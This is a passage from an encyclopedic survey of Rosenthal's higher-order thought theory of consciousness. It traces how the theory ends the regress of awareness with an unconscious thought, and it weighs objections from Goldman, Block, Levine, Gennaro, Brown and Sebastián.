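A and B must occur at the same time, because a state is conscious only while its subject is aware of it. If they could occur at different times, a woman who realised at dinner that she must have seen a red light at noon might make her seeing conscious hours after it had ended. Someone with a headache may stop noticing it during an interesting conversation and notice it again afterwards. People naturally describe this as one headache that lasted all afternoon, not a series of short, identical ones. On Rosenthal's theory, the headache continues throughout, while the thoughts about it stop and start. But A and B need not begin together. Rosenthal and Weisberg cite experiments by Benjamin Libet and Patrick Haggard as evidence that people become aware of their mental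 states slightly after they occur. A state that ended before awareness of it began would be a hard case for the theory.

Finally, because the awareness has to seem direct, the driver must not seem to herself to have worked out that she is seeing red. Rosenthal excludes only conscious inference, since people also make inferences unconsciously and one of these might produce B. Appealing to conscious inference in an account of consciousness looks circular, but he avoids the circle by applying the theory to inference as well, so that a conscious inference is one that the person is aware of making. B can have any origin, as long as the driver is not aware of having inferred or observed that she is seeing red.

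Rosenthal does not even require A to cause B. A headache that is conscious at two o'clock and unconscious at three is present at both times, so something else, such as distraction, must help explain the difference.

### Seeing red unconsciously, consciously and introspectively

While absorbed in conversation, the driver brakes at a red light. A, her perception of the light, must occur, since otherwise she would not have braked. But she has no thought about A, so A is unconscious. She is still aware of the light in the sense that A represents it and guides what she does.

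At the next junction she sees the light in the ordinary way. A occurs again, this time with B, the thought that she is seeing red. A is now conscious, but B is unconscious because she has no thought about B. If asked what was on her mind, she would mention the light, or perhaps seeing it, but not a thought about seeing it.

At a third junction, she has been reading about philosophy and decides to examine her experience of red. She now has a third-order thought, C, that she thinks she is seeing red. C makes B conscious, and B makes A conscious, as before. C is unconscious. Giustina and Kriegel, in *Two Kinds of Introspection*, point out that the introspective state here is B, not C. The driver introspects by having a conscious thought about her seeing, and C only makes that thought conscious. Rosenthal thinks this also explains why introspection feels like something one does, while ordinary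 awareness of one's experience does not. Conscious thinking generally feels active, and B is conscious only when she introspects.

By the same rule, if a person has *n* states, each about the one below it, the lowest *n* − 1 are conscious and the top one is not. Whether people can have a conscious third-order thought, with a fourth-order thought about it, depends on human psychology. Giustina and Kriegel note that the theory can allow for such thoughts if they occur and need not account for them if they don't.

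The series can stop anywhere because whether a state is conscious depends only on whether there is a suitable thought about it, not on whether there is another thought about *that* thought. Giustina and Kriegel compare becoming conscious to becoming an uncle. A man becomes an uncle when his sister has a child, even if he is asleep in another country and nothing in him changes. Their comparison can be extended to the regress. For the man to be an uncle there must be a child, but the child need not be an uncle or an aunt, so no infinite regress follows. If consciousness is a relation of this kind, A can be conscious because of B even if there is no C.

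The comparison works only if B makes A conscious simply by occurring, so an opponent has to deny this. If B had to change A, A's consciousness would consist in that change, and B would only be its cause. Rosenthal holds that A does not have to change, because for A to be conscious just is for the driver to be suitably aware of it.

Rosenthal also uses introspection to argue for the theory. Ordinary conscious states seem to fall between unconscious states and introspected ones. If an unconscious state comes with no higher-order thought, and an introspected state comes with a conscious one, it is natural to think that an ordinary conscious state comes with an *unconscious* one. But this assumes that all three kinds of state differ in the higher-order thoughts that accompany them. Someone who explains ordinary consciousness in another way, for example by the wide availability of a state's content,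 could accept Rosenthal's account of introspection and reject the rest of his theory.

### Why the account is not circular

Rosenthal would want the series to end in an unconscious state even if there were no regress to avoid, because he thinks an informative explanation of consciousness requires it. If every mental state were conscious, explaining consciousness in terms of mental states would be circular. The alternative would be to explain it directly in terms of something that is not mental, such as the activity of nerve cells, and few people can see how to do that.

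If some mental states are unconscious, a theorist can first explain conscious states in terms of unconscious ones, and then try to explain the unconscious ones in terms of the brain. Rosenthal compares trying to explain conscious states directly in terms of the brain to trying to explain cell division directly from the laws of particle physics. This argument shows what an explanation of consciousness would have to be like, but not that there is one. As Rosenthal recognises, a follower of Descartes could accept the argument and conclude that consciousness has no explanation.

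A critic can raise the charge of circularity in another form, since the theory explains a conscious state by the fact that someone is conscious *of* it. Rosenthal answers that a person's being conscious of something is a different property from a state's being conscious. He adds that "a state of consciousness" is ambiguous in the same way, since it can mean either a state that a person is aware of being in or a state that makes her aware of something else. B is a state of consciousness only in the second sense.

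Rosenthal has to show that a person can be in a mental state without being aware of it, and he uses everyday cases to do so. At a noisy party, a guest ignores the conversation behind her until somebody mentions her name, and then her attention turns to it at once. She must have been hearing the conversation in some way, or her name would not have stood out, yet until that moment she was not aware of hearing it. According to Rosenthal, such cases don't come to mind easily because people are necessarily unaware of them.

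Someone may still insist that whatever makes a state conscious must itself be conscious. Rosenthal replies that this assumes what is in dispute. If a conscious state is simply one the person is aware of, then B only has to make her aware of A, as the guest's unnoticed hearing made her aware of the talk behind her. This reply shows that the theory is not circular, but it relies on the claim that unnoticed hearing is a kind of awareness. A critic may say instead that the guest's brain was processing the sound but she was not aware of it until she heard her name.

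### Thoughts that nobody can find by looking inward

On Rosenthal's theory, the driver cannot use introspection to catch her higher-order thought B while it is unconscious. She will not notice B unless the further thought C occurs, and C would make B conscious. Her failure to find an unconscious higher-order thought is therefore not evidence against the theory, since the theory implies that she will fail. It is not evidence for the theory either, because she would also fail if there were no such thoughts.

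Rosenthal therefore treats unconscious higher-order thoughts as theoretical posits. He thinks the case for them must rest on what they explain, as it does for a particle that nobody can see.

One argument starts from learning to taste wine. Two wines may taste the same to a beginner, but after she learns the words that wine tasters use, she can sometimes taste a difference. Rosenthal and Weisberg suggest that the two taste sensations differed all along, and that the new words gave her the concepts to think of them as different. They argue that if finer thoughts about a sensation can make the experience finer, such thoughts may also be what makes the sensation an experience for her at all. Their account of the wine case is plausible, although practice may also change the sensations themselves. The last step is less secure, because something that can sharpen an experience may not be able to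 create one.

Rosenthal also argues from speech. A man can express his thought that it is raining by saying "it's raining", or he can report the thought by saying "I think it's raining". In conversation the two sentences are nearly interchangeable, and people often cannot remember which one they used. Rosenthal believes that Brentano relied on a similar equivalence when he treated a mental act and the awareness of it as one. But the sentences are true under different conditions. If the man mistakes the sound of a garden sprinkler for rain, "it's raining" is false and "I think it's raining" is true. Rosenthal infers that the two sentences express different thoughts. Since the report is about the man's own thinking, it must express a higher-order thought.

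People who can talk can report their conscious states directly, but not their unconscious ones. Rosenthal argues that the best explanation is that a higher-order thought already accompanies each conscious state, ready to be expressed. But the evidence is only about what people *can* report. It fits equally well with the view that people form the higher-order thought only when they report the state, and until then are merely able to form it.

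### Inner perception and mere dispositions

William Lycan, who pictured the mind as a large organisation with many levels of departments, kept Armstrong's perceptual model. In a passage that Rosenthal and Weisberg quote, he describes the monitoring that makes a state conscious as "the functioning of internal attention mechanisms directed upon lower-order psychological states". Like a series of higher-order thoughts, a series of such monitors ends with one that is not itself monitored. Lycan and Rosenthal disagree about whether the last state is more like a perception or a thought.

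Rosenthal's main objection to inner perception is that perceiving always involves some sensory quality. When the driver sees the light, her sensation has a quality that she recognises as red. If she also perceived her seeing, that second perception should have a quality too. If that quality is the redness of the seeing itself, the awareness is no longer clearly separate from the seeing, and the purpose of the model was to separate them. Rosenthal notes the resemblance to Aristotle's puzzle about whether a sense other than sight could perceive that we see. If the inner perception instead has a new quality of its own, the theory has to explain that quality as well as the redness, and nobody has ever noticed such a quality, even when introspecting.

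Lycan agrees that there are no such extra qualities. He bases the comparison on how inner awareness works, and says that people can choose which of their mental states to be aware of, much as they can choose where to look. Rosenthal and Weisberg answer that people can also choose what to think about. Lycan also argues that a person can experience far more shades of colour than she has concepts for, so thoughts would be too coarse to capture her experience. They reply that she can think of one shade as slightly brighter than another, or as having more blue in it, without a separate concept for each. Since both sides agree that the higher-order state has no sensory quality, little disagreement remains, and none of it affects where the series stops.

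Peter Carruthers, a philosopher at the University of Maryland, changed the theory so that the driver's seeing is conscious if it is disposed to cause a higher-order thought, whether or not she has one. More exactly, the seeing must be available to the part of her mind that attributes mental states to people. The series can then stop at A, because no thought B has to occur, so there is no unconscious thought at the top.

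Carruthers's main reason was economy. A glance at a busy street takes in a great deal of detail, and it would be wasteful, and perhaps beyond the brain's capacity, to represent all of it again in thoughts about seeing it. In *Dispositionalist higher-order thought theory (2)*, Carruthers holds that actual and merely possible higher-order thoughts explain the feel of experience equally well, so the choice between them has to rest on considerations such as economy. Rosenthal replies that people see much less detail than they suppose. Away from the centre of the visual field, one vague thought may cover a large area. Nobody knows how much of the brain such thoughts require, so it is too early to say there is no room for them.

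Rosenthal objects, as mentioned earlier, that being disposed to be aware of something is not being aware of it. Weisberg and Rosenthal support this by asking the reader whether she can feel her left foot. Most people can once asked, so a moment earlier they were already disposed to become aware of the feeling. If the disposition were enough, the feeling would have been conscious all along, but it does not seem to have been. Carruthers might reply that only some dispositions count, but he would then have to explain which ones and why.

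Carruthers replies that what a mental state represents depends partly on what it is disposed to cause. If A is disposed to cause the thought "I am seeing red", then A already represents both the red light and the driver's seeing of it, and A itself makes her aware of her seeing. This brings his view close to Brentano's, since a single state now has two objects. Rosenthal and Weisberg object that every state that *could* become conscious in this way would already be conscious, including the feeling in the left foot. Carruthers could accept this and say that the feeling was conscious but outside the person's attention. The example therefore counts strongly against him only for readers who are sure that they were not feeling their foot.

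Rosenthal's position on dispositions is less clear than his complaint suggests. In the 1997 paper he notes that flammability is both a disposition to burn and an actual chemical property, and he allows that an account of how the mind's parts work might describe higher-order thoughts in terms of dispositions. He also says that being disposed to have a conscious thought is the same as having that thought unconsciously, so the rival theory probably reduces to his. This can't be right in general, since people are disposed to agree with endless truths about numbers that they have never thought of, even unconsciously. If the two were the same, Rosenthal's complaint would also fail, because a disposition to have a conscious higher-order thought would then make a person aware of her state.

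### A top state that does not appear

Rosenthal's reply to the regress commits him to saying that when the driver consciously sees red, B makes it seem to her that she is seeing red, but she is not aware of B. Rosenthal thinks this is why so many philosophers have believed that conscious states make us aware of them without the help of another state. Because a person is aware of her seeing but not of what makes her aware of it, the awareness appears to belong to the seeing. He compares this belief to the idea, common before Galileo, that stones fall because of something in their own nature. The comparison explains how the belief could be natural and false, but it does not show that the belief is false. He says himself that what people notice about their experience fits either view.

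Joseph Levine and Karen Neander asked what would happen if the two levels disagreed. Suppose that A is a sensation of red, but B is a thought that the driver is seeing green. Rosenthal and Weisberg answer that her experience would be like seeing green, because the higher-order state alone determines how her mind appears to her. A could still have its usual effects. She might brake because her visual system had registered a red light, even though the light seemed green to her.

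B might even occur when there is no seeing for it to be about. The psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson found that people sometimes sincerely report mental states that they are not in, and Rosenthal thinks that in such cases they probably have a higher-order thought but not the state it is about. Strictly speaking, he says, no state is then conscious, since the state does not exist, but the person may be unable to tell the difference.

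Introspection would not give the driver a reliable way to check. If she examines her experience, the third-order thought C makes her aware of B and determines how B appears to her. She may learn that she thinks she is seeing green, but not that this thought is wrong. As long as C is the last thought in the series, she will not be aware that she is relying on it.

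## Objections to letting an unconscious state confer consciousness (1993–2026)

### Thinking about a rock

Rosenthal's reply to the regress depends on the idea that an unconscious thought can make another mental state conscious. In 1993 the philosopher Alvin Goldman pointed out that thoughts do not usually have this effect on the things they are about. "A rock does not become conscious when someone has a belief about it," he wrote (quoted in Brons 2017, *The Problem of the Rock and the Grammar of Consciousness*), and he asked why a mental state should be any different. Robert Van Gulick later raised the same problem using the example of a desk lamp.

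Lycan replied that rocks are not mental. People call a mental state conscious when its owner is conscious of it, but they do not use the word that way for stones. On this view, the driver's thought changes her seeing no more than a thought about a rock changes the rock. Both thoughts make someone aware of something, but we call only the seeing conscious. Conscious and unconscious seeing still differ, since a blindsight patient lacks the awareness, but the difference is in what the person is aware of rather than in the seeing.

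Rosenthal himself replied, in his 1997 paper, that Goldman had assumed what he needed to prove. The example seems absurd, he argued, only to someone who already thinks that consciousness is an intrinsic property, one that a thing has regardless of its relations to anything else. The philosopher Alex Byrne answered that the reasoning is more likely to go the other way. A person with no view about intrinsic properties can consider the rock, see that thinking about it does not make it conscious, and conclude that consciousness must be intrinsic. Byrne seems right, so Rosenthal's reply does not defeat the objection.

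Brons uses grammar to try to answer the objection that thinking about a rock would make the rock conscious. If John is eating a steak, then John is eating. If Jane opens the door, then the door opens, so here the object becomes the subject. "Fly" allows both inferences, because if Linda is flying a plane, then Linda is flying and so is the plane. Brons argues that "conscious" works like "fly". If Jake is conscious of his thought about breakfast, then Jake is conscious and so is the thought, but the thought is conscious only in the sense that someone is conscious *of* it. A rock is also conscious in that sense whenever someone thinks about it, though this sounds odd in English. The conclusion seems absurd because we hear it as the claim that the rock is aware of things, which does not follow.

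This answers Goldman if for a state to be conscious is just for its owner to be aware of it. But philosophers often call a state conscious when there is, in Thomas Nagel's phrase, "something it is like" to be in it, as there is to see red or have a headache. Farrell (2017), in *Higher-order theories of consciousness and what-it-is-like-ness*, calls higher-order theories "ambitious" if they try to explain this as well. Goldman's question is still a fair one for these theories. Nobody expects there to be something it is like to be a rock just because a geologist is thinking about it, so an ambitious theorist has to explain why a thought about a perception should be accompanied by a feel.

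Rocco Gennaro, an American philosopher who defends a version of the theory, offers such an explanation. Following Kant, he holds that the senses first supply information passively. Some of it reaches the level of unconscious mental states, which become conscious only when the mind applies the concepts contained in a higher-order thought to them. A perception can combine with concepts to form an experience of a blue house *as* a blue house, but a rock cannot combine with anyone's thought about it. In *Misrepresentation, Empty HOTs, and Intrinsic HOTs* (2015), Gennaro counts this as one advantage of treating the thought and the perception as parts of a single complex state.

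This distinguishes perceptions from rocks. It also departs from Rosenthal, who holds that a perception can be conscious without changing or joining up with anything. It is also unclear whether applying concepts is enough. The party guest who suddenly hears her name must have recognised it while she was still unaware of hearing the conversation, and recognising a name takes a concept. Gennaro can answer that only concepts in a *higher-order* thought count, but then he must explain why only those concepts produce an experience.

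Fred Adams and Charlotte Shreve put the worry more generally in 2017. They asked how something that lacks consciousness could give it to something else that also lacks it. Gennaro replied in *In Defense of H.O.T. Theory* (2017) that this looks like a demand to solve what David Chalmers calls the "hard problem", the question of why brain activity produces experience at all. Any theory that explains consciousness in other terms must at some point appeal to things that are not conscious. Gennaro asked whether Adams and Shreve would accept any theory of that kind.

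He is right that their question proves too much if it rests on the principle that nothing can give what it lacks. Two colourless liquids, for example, can turn pink when mixed. But chemists can explain why the mixture absorbs the light it does, and no one can yet explain in the same way why a thought about seeing should give the seeing a feel. A theory on which the thought was conscious would have the same gap to fill and would also face a regress, so the thought's being unconscious is not the real difficulty.

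### Knowing that one's state is conscious

Goldman also raised an objection about knowledge. He argued that someone who is consciously thinking about Vienna has excellent evidence that her thought is conscious, just because she is having it. On Rosenthal's theory, her thought is made conscious by another thought that she is not aware of, so it is hard to see how she could get this evidence just by having the first one.

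Carruthers answers by comparing the theory with the discovery that water is H₂O. People could tell that a glass contained water long before anyone had heard of hydrogen. Similarly, a woman can tell that her thought about Vienna is conscious without knowing that a higher-order thought makes it so. Goldman accepts that his argument has no force against a theory of this kind. He aims it at the claim that "conscious" *means* "accompanied by a higher-order thought", just as "bachelor" means "unmarried man". Nobody can have evidence that Peter is a bachelor without evidence that he is unmarried.

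Marchesi (2021), in *A heterodox defense of the actualist higher-order thought theory*, defends Rosenthal even on that stronger reading. The driver's higher-order thought is "I am seeing red", not "I am *consciously* seeing red". This thought makes it seem to her that she is seeing red, and so may give her evidence that she is, but it does not make it seem that her seeing is conscious. Adding levels would not help, because the third-order thought would be "I am thinking about my seeing red", which does not mention consciousness either. Marchesi concludes that being in a conscious state does not automatically give a person evidence that the state is conscious.

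This reply has a more serious drawback than Carruthers's. If someone asks the driver whether she consciously sees the light, she will say yes without hesitation, and it would be surprising if she had to gather evidence first. A defender could say that she easily infers "I am aware of seeing red" from "I am seeing red". She may, but the comparison with water avoids the problem without requiring this inference. In either case, the objection does not show that the highest thought must be conscious.

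### Whether the explanation goes in a circle

Rosenthal holds that some mental states are unconscious, partly because explaining conscious states by mental states would be circular if all mental states were conscious. Marchesi refines this argument by distinguishing two ways in which Universality, the claim that all mental states are conscious, could be true. If being conscious were part of the *concept* of a mental state, the explanation would be circular. If all mental states simply happened to be conscious, as all ravens happen to be black, the explanation would not be circular, because one could understand what a mental state is without mentioning consciousness, but it would lead to an infinite regress of mental states.

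Rosenthal's explanation would also be circular if all *thoughts* were conscious by definition, even if pains and perceptions were not. He denies this as well.

In 2001 the philosopher Mark Rowlands argued that these denials do not go far enough. Even if no mental state has to be conscious, he argued, every mental state could become conscious, or at least belongs to a type whose other members could. He regarded even this weak link as a logical connection between the concepts of a mental state and of consciousness. If he is right, nobody can fully understand what a thought is without already understanding what it is for a state to be conscious, so the theory uses the notion it is supposed to explain.

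Carruthers again answers that the theory is a hypothesis, not an analysis of a concept. Rosenthal also describes it as a hypothesis. Marchesi finds this hard to reconcile with Rosenthal's care to avoid circularity, which Marchesi thinks would be pointless unless the theory were at least partly conceptual. But hypotheses can be circular too. Someone who says that a pill causes sleep because it has the power to cause sleep is not offering a definition, but still explains nothing. So Rosenthal has good reason to avoid circularity whether or not his theory is conceptual, and calling the theory a hypothesis does not answer Rowlands.

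In his own answer, Marchesi grants, for the sake of argument, that the theory analyses a concept. He denies that the concept of a thing includes a property just because the thing can have it. Any bachelor could become the chief executive of Apple, but one can understand what a bachelor is without having heard of Apple. He adds that Rowlands's standard would rule out good definitions. A parent is someone who has a child, and the child may become a parent too, but this does not make the definition circular. The same goes for the traditional definition of knowledge as justified true belief, since people can have knowledge about their own beliefs.

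These examples defeat the general principle that Rowlands needs. They do not answer someone who thinks that a state is mental *because* it could be conscious, since nobody thinks that a man is a bachelor because he could run Apple. Some philosophers, including John Searle, have argued that a state can be about something only because of some connection with consciousness. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that if they are right, consciousness cannot be reduced to states that are about things. A higher-order thought would then be the kind of state it is because it could become conscious, and Rowlands's circularity objection would apply again.

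Rosenthal therefore needs to explain what makes a state a thought without mentioning consciousness, for example by appealing to what usually causes the state and how it affects other states and behaviour. Many philosophers of mind accept such explanations for reasons unrelated to the regress, so the charge of circularity is only as strong as the case against these explanations.

### When the highest thought is wrong

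The most persistent objection concerns a driver who has a sensation of red but a higher-order thought that she is seeing green. Byrne raised such cases in 1997, before Neander and Levine, and Levine considered three possible results. If the driver's experience is like seeing green, her visual sensation contributes nothing to how it feels, although the theory was supposed to explain consciousness as a relation between two states. If her experience is like seeing red, the higher-order thought makes no difference to how it feels. If she has no experience at all, the theory's defenders have to explain why consciousness requires the two states to match.

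Rosenthal and Weisberg choose the first answer. They also allow "empty" higher-order thoughts, which are about a state that does not exist. They compare such a state to a hallucinated pink elephant, which appears to the person but is not there.

Ned Block, a philosopher at New York University, argued in 2011 that this makes the theory untenable. Farrell sets out the argument in steps, which are easiest to follow using pain as an example. Suppose a man has a suitable higher-order thought that he has a headache, but has no headache.

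1. His headache is conscious, because he has a suitable thought about it, and yet he has no headache.
2. If his headache is conscious, there is something it is like for him to have it.
3. If there is something it is like for him to have it, the feel of a headache is occurring.
4. If the feel of a headache is occurring, he has a headache.
5. So he has a headache and he does not.

In ordinary English, the third step looks like the one to reject. There is something it is like for a person to have a migraine even on a day when she doesn't have one, which is why she tries to avoid them. Similarly, Farrell points out, there is some time it takes Rihanna to run a mile even while she is sitting down. But higher-order theorists cannot reject the third step on these grounds, because on the ordinary reading a headache has its feel whenever a person has the headache, whereas on their theory a headache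 she is unaware of has no feel. They have to reject the fourth step instead, and say that the feel of a headache can occur because a person represents herself as having one.

Block says that this "amounts to abusing the notion of what-it-is-like-ness". Farrell agrees that it changes the subject. He thinks higher-order theorists answer an argument that gives the words a special meaning, and don't answer Block's argument.

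This seems too quick as a refutation. A theorist who thinks that the feel of a headache is a matter of how the man's mind appears to him will deny the fourth step for that reason, and Block needs more than the ordinary meaning of a phrase to show that the theorist is wrong. But Farrell also identifies a real problem for defenders of the transitivity principle. Weisberg and others support the principle by pointing to the word "for" in Nagel's phrase. If there is something it is like *for* the driver to see red, they say, she must be aware of seeing it. They face Block's argument if they use the phrase in its ordinary sense, but if they use it in a special sense, a sceptic need not agree that it describes her own experiences, and the phrase no longer supports the principle.

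In his 2026 restatement, Rosenthal points out, as he did in 2018, that a higher-order theory does not imply that such errors ever happen. A theorist worried about them could add that they never do. Rosenthal suspects that this would not satisfy his opponents, because they want a theory that makes such errors impossible without any addition, and he says they have not explained why a theory should do this. He also repeats Weisberg's point that the objection arguably depends on treating consciousness as intrinsic to the state.

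Marchesi thinks the opponents believe that awareness of a mental state is tied so closely to the state that the awareness cannot occur without it. Adding a rule that the two always occur together does not describe this tie, and he proposes a closer one on Rosenthal's behalf. If the first-order state is part of the higher-order thought, the thought cannot occur without it, provided that a whole cannot exist without all of its parts. Brentano accepted this principle, but it is controversial, since people do not usually think that a car ceases to exist when it loses a mirror. The two states would still be distinct, because a part is not identical to the whole.

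Marchesi's model would rule out empty higher-order thoughts but not mistaken ones. A higher-order thought could contain the driver's sensation of red as a part and still classify it as green, just as a letter can misdescribe a photograph enclosed with it. So the model would not rule out the case that Levine and Neander started from.

Rosenthal's preferred reply is that such errors really occur. His main evidence is change blindness, described earlier, for which he cites experiments by Diego Fernandez-Duque and Ian Thornton. He argues that if people can be wrong about how they are seeing something, being aware of a state that does not exist is only an extreme case of the same error.

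The experiments are good evidence that a person's reports can differ from what her visual system has registered, but weaker evidence that she has a false higher-order thought. Her visual system may hold records of both the old scene and the new one. If so, she may be correctly aware of the old record. Marchesi notes that Asger Kirkeby-Hinrup has questioned whether Rosenthal's examples involve such misrepresentation. Even a clear case of a higher-order thought that gets a colour wrong would not establish that a higher-order thought about a state that does not exist can produce an experience.

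Rosenthal had earlier argued that since people can be in unconscious mental states, which do not appear to them, there is no reason to insist that whatever appears to them must exist. Marchesi replies that these are different questions. Fires can burn without smoke, but that does not show that there can be smoke without fire.

Gennaro gives the third answer to Levine, that a driver whose sensation is of red and whose thought is of green has no colour experience. He argues that an unconscious thought without an object cannot be an experience, because Rosenthal himself says that higher-order thoughts have no sensory qualities. He also rejects the comparison with hallucination. Someone who hallucinates an elephant is in a conscious state, so the inner equivalent would be a conscious, introspective thought that is mistaken about the mind, not an unconscious thought without an object.

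Gennaro allows an imperfect match between the two states. A patient with associative agnosia, who can see objects but not recognise them, may apply only the concepts "silver", "roundish" and "object" to a whistle, and on Gennaro's view her experience has just those features. Only incompatible concepts, such as red all over and green all over, prevent an experience. This keeps both states involved in every experience, as the original theory was meant to do. But he has not described a mechanism that would make the experience disappear when the states conflict, and if Rosenthal is right about change blindness, it does not disappear.

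### Brown's version: the higher-order state is the experience

Several philosophers have given up the headache argument's assumption that the conscious state and the experience are the same thing. Jonah Wilberg proposed in 2010 that when a higher-order thought is empty, there is no conscious state, because the thought has no state to make conscious. Berger replied in *Consciousness is Not a Property of States* that consciousness belongs to the person, not to her states. On this view, Rosenthal's man with no headache is conscious *as* someone with a headache, and it doesn't matter that there is no headache to be conscious.

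Richard Brown, a philosopher in New York, went further in a 2015 paper. On his version, having the higher-order state *is* having the experience. When the driver has the thought B that she is seeing red, it feels like something to be in B. Her visual sensation A is the state that B represents her as being in. If A is missing, her experience is the same, because B is still there.

*The Consciousness Paradox*, a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews of Gennaro's book of that name, describes an ambiguity in the transitivity principle. The principle may mean that a driver is aware of a particular state, her seeing of red. Or it may mean that she is aware of *herself* as being in such a state. On the second reading, she can be aware of herself as seeing red when she is not, much as she can think of herself as late when she is on time.

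In *Being Self-Involved Without Thinking About It*, Sebastián reaches a similar position by distinguishing two uses of "conscious state". A state is *transitively conscious* if the person is aware of herself as being in it, and *phenomenally conscious* if there is something it is like to be in it. A is transitively conscious, and B is phenomenally conscious. In an empty case, the driver is not in A but has the experience because she is in B. The contradiction disappears because "conscious" applied to one state in the first step of the argument and to another in the last.

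This version also changes the question about the rock. B no longer has to make A conscious, so the theorist does not have to explain how an unconscious thought could do that, but does have to explain why B should feel like anything when so many other unconscious thoughts do not. For example, a person can unconsciously solve a problem while busy with something else, and there seems to be nothing it is like to do that thinking. Saying that B represents the person's own mind distinguishes it from such thinking but does not yet explain why B should feel like anything.

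In Rosenthal's version, the regress ends in a thought that is not conscious in any sense, while in Brown's it ends in an experience that the driver is not aware of having unless a third-order thought makes her aware of it. Some will object that the transitivity principle was supposed to exclude experiences their owners are unaware of. Sebastián replies that the experience makes her aware that she is seeing red, and that nothing in how it feels requires it to make her aware of itself as well. He responds similarly to Sartre's argument from our ability to say at once what we are doing. A man who answers that he is reading must be aware that he is reading, which is not the same as being aware of that awareness.

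### An error with nothing above it

All sides can agree that if the driver's highest-order thought is false, she cannot notice the error from within at that moment, because noticing it would require a further state about that thought.

Through introspection, she may learn only that she thinks she is seeing green. To find out that this thought is false, she needs information about her visual state from another source. For example, she might notice a second later that her foot has moved to the brake, and wonder why she would brake at a green light.

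How much this matters depends on which version of the theory is right. On Rosenthal's version, the driver is mistaken about her own seeing and has no sign of the mistake. On Brown's, she is mistaken about her visual sensation but not about her experience. The thought is the experience, so her experience really is like seeing green. On Gennaro's, a gross error leaves her with no colour experience, so whenever she has one, her thought and her sensation are at least compatible. But she may still fail to notice when the experience is missing, since noticing it would take another higher-order thought.

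A false thought can end the series as well as a true one can, so the possibility of error does not restart the regress of awareness. But it does show that when the series ends in an unconscious thought, the person is relying on something she cannot check at the time, and none of the replies to Block changes that.

### A regress from the word "I"

The most recent of these objections is in Sebastián's *Drop it like it's HOT* (2018). He accepts that an unconscious thought at the top would stop the original regress, but argues that the word "I" in that thought starts another.

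The driver's thought B has to be about herself *as* herself. Sebastián borrows an example from the philosopher John Perry, who follows a trail of sugar round a supermarket, looking for the shopper with the torn bag, without realising that the bag is in his own trolley. He is thinking about himself all along, but he stops and deals with the bag only when he thinks "*I* am making the mess". A theory that relies on such thoughts should explain what makes them about oneself *as* oneself.

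Rosenthal proposed in 2011 that B represents the seeing as belonging to some individual, and that the driver is *disposed* to identify that individual as the one who has B if the question arises. It rarely does, so B can remain unconscious. He cannot accept the more obvious proposal, that B means "the person who is thinking this thought is seeing red", because B would then make the driver aware of B itself, and so B would be conscious.

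Sebastián builds the regress from this disposition:

1. The "I" in B refers to the driver as herself only if she is disposed to identify the person B is about as the person who has B.
2. She can make this identification only if she can become aware of B. If someone asked her about a thought she was unaware of having, she would not know which thought the question was about. So it must be possible for B to be conscious.
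3. B can be conscious only if she can have a third-order thought, C, that *she* is thinking that she is seeing red.
4. C also contains an "I", so by the same reasoning it must be possible for C to be conscious. That requires a possible fourth-order thought, D, and so on without end.

The series consists of thoughts that she *could* have, and Sebastián does not claim that she would need to have them all at once. But for each thought, there must be some circumstances in which a person with her abilities could have the next one.

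People's abilities are limited, so there is a limit to the order of thought the driver could ever have. Suppose her highest-order possible thought is D. She cannot have a thought about D, so D cannot be conscious, and she is not disposed to identify the person D is about as the person who has it. The "I" in D therefore does not refer to her in the right way, and D cannot make C conscious. If C cannot be conscious, the "I" in C also does not refer to her in the right way, so C cannot make B conscious. For the same reason, B cannot make her seeing of the light conscious. The argument works the same way whether the limit is the fourth order or the four-hundredth. Since people do have conscious experiences, Sebastián concludes that the theory is false.

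In the original regress, the top state could confer consciousness without being conscious itself. Here every state must be *capable* of being conscious before it can confer consciousness, and the top state is not. The failure then passes down the series, much as Sartre thought ignorance would.

A defender might say that the driver could make the identification unconsciously. Sebastián replies that the only reason to think people have such a disposition is a wish to save the theory. He also doubts that an unconscious identification would be something *she* did rather than something that happened in a part of her. This second objection is weak against Rosenthal, who already attributes unconscious thoughts to the whole person. The first has more force, because Rosenthal describes the disposition as one that manifests when a question arises, and people answer questions about thoughts they are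 aware of.

Another reply is that a thing can have a disposition even when something prevents it from showing. A glass in thick packaging is still fragile, though it will not break if dropped. Perhaps the driver is disposed to make identifications at every level, and the limits of her memory prevent her from doing so. Sebastián responds that packaging is external to the glass, whereas her limits belong to the mind that the theory describes.

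That contrast is less decisive than it looks. We normally say that someone who has learned to add can add any two numbers, although some are so long that she would die before she finished. Her lifespan and memory are facts about her, yet we do not conclude that she has learned to add only short numbers. A defender of Rosenthal could likewise say that a person who understands the word "I" uses the same ability at every level when she recognises herself as the thinker of any of her thoughts that she becomes aware of.

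The closest published reply comes from a separate dispute. The philosopher Javier Vidal holds that a belief about oneself as oneself is always conscious, because anyone who has such a belief also knows that she has it. Sebastián objected in 2017 that this leads to an infinite series of conscious beliefs. In *Respuesta a Sebastián* (2018), Vidal accepts that the series is infinite but uses an idea from Sydney Shoemaker to argue that it is harmless. For example, most Latin Americans believe that Santiago is the capital of Chile, though they seldom think about it. According to Shoemaker, believing that one has this belief requires only the belief itself, the concepts of belief and of oneself, and a certain degree of rationality. Third-order and higher beliefs require no further concepts, so infinitely many beliefs can rest on the same finite basis.

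Rosenthal could use this idea to explain how one finite ability might underlie an unlimited series of dispositions, but he would need more than that. Vidal is concerned with standing beliefs, which people can have while asleep, whereas Rosenthal's theory requires thoughts that actually occur. Sebastián's fourth step is about whether such thoughts *could* occur. A person may believe, in Shoemaker's sense, that she believes that she believes something, to any number of levels, and still be unable to think the hundredth-order thought.

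Rosenthal could more simply give up his 2011 explanation of "I". A sign on a map that reads "You are here" refers to the place where it stands, and no second sign has to point to it. The "I" in a thought might similarly refer to whoever has the thought, whether or not she could ever identify herself as its thinker. The thought could be about herself *as* herself because of its effect on what she does, as when Perry stops following the trail and sees to his own bag. An unconscious thought can have such effects, so B could refer to the driver in the right way even if she could never become aware of it.

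This would stop the second regress at its first step. The idea would need developing, because Perry's realisation was conscious and it is not obvious what an ordinary higher-order thought leads a person to do. Sebastián exempts any higher-order theory that does not need the first-person concept, and mentions Sam Coleman's as a possible example. His argument therefore counts against Rosenthal's account of how the highest thought refers to its thinker, and a theory with a different account could still end in an unconscious thought.

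## States that represent themselves: the return to Brentano's answer (2003–2021)

Rosenthal stops the regress by holding that the driver's awareness of her seeing is a second, unconscious state. Other philosophers who accept the transitivity principle have given up Distinctness instead, as Brentano did. On their view, the driver's seeing the red light and her awareness of seeing it belong to a single state. In *The Same-Order Monitoring Theory of Consciousness*, Kriegel (2007) lists more than a dozen authors who hold such views.

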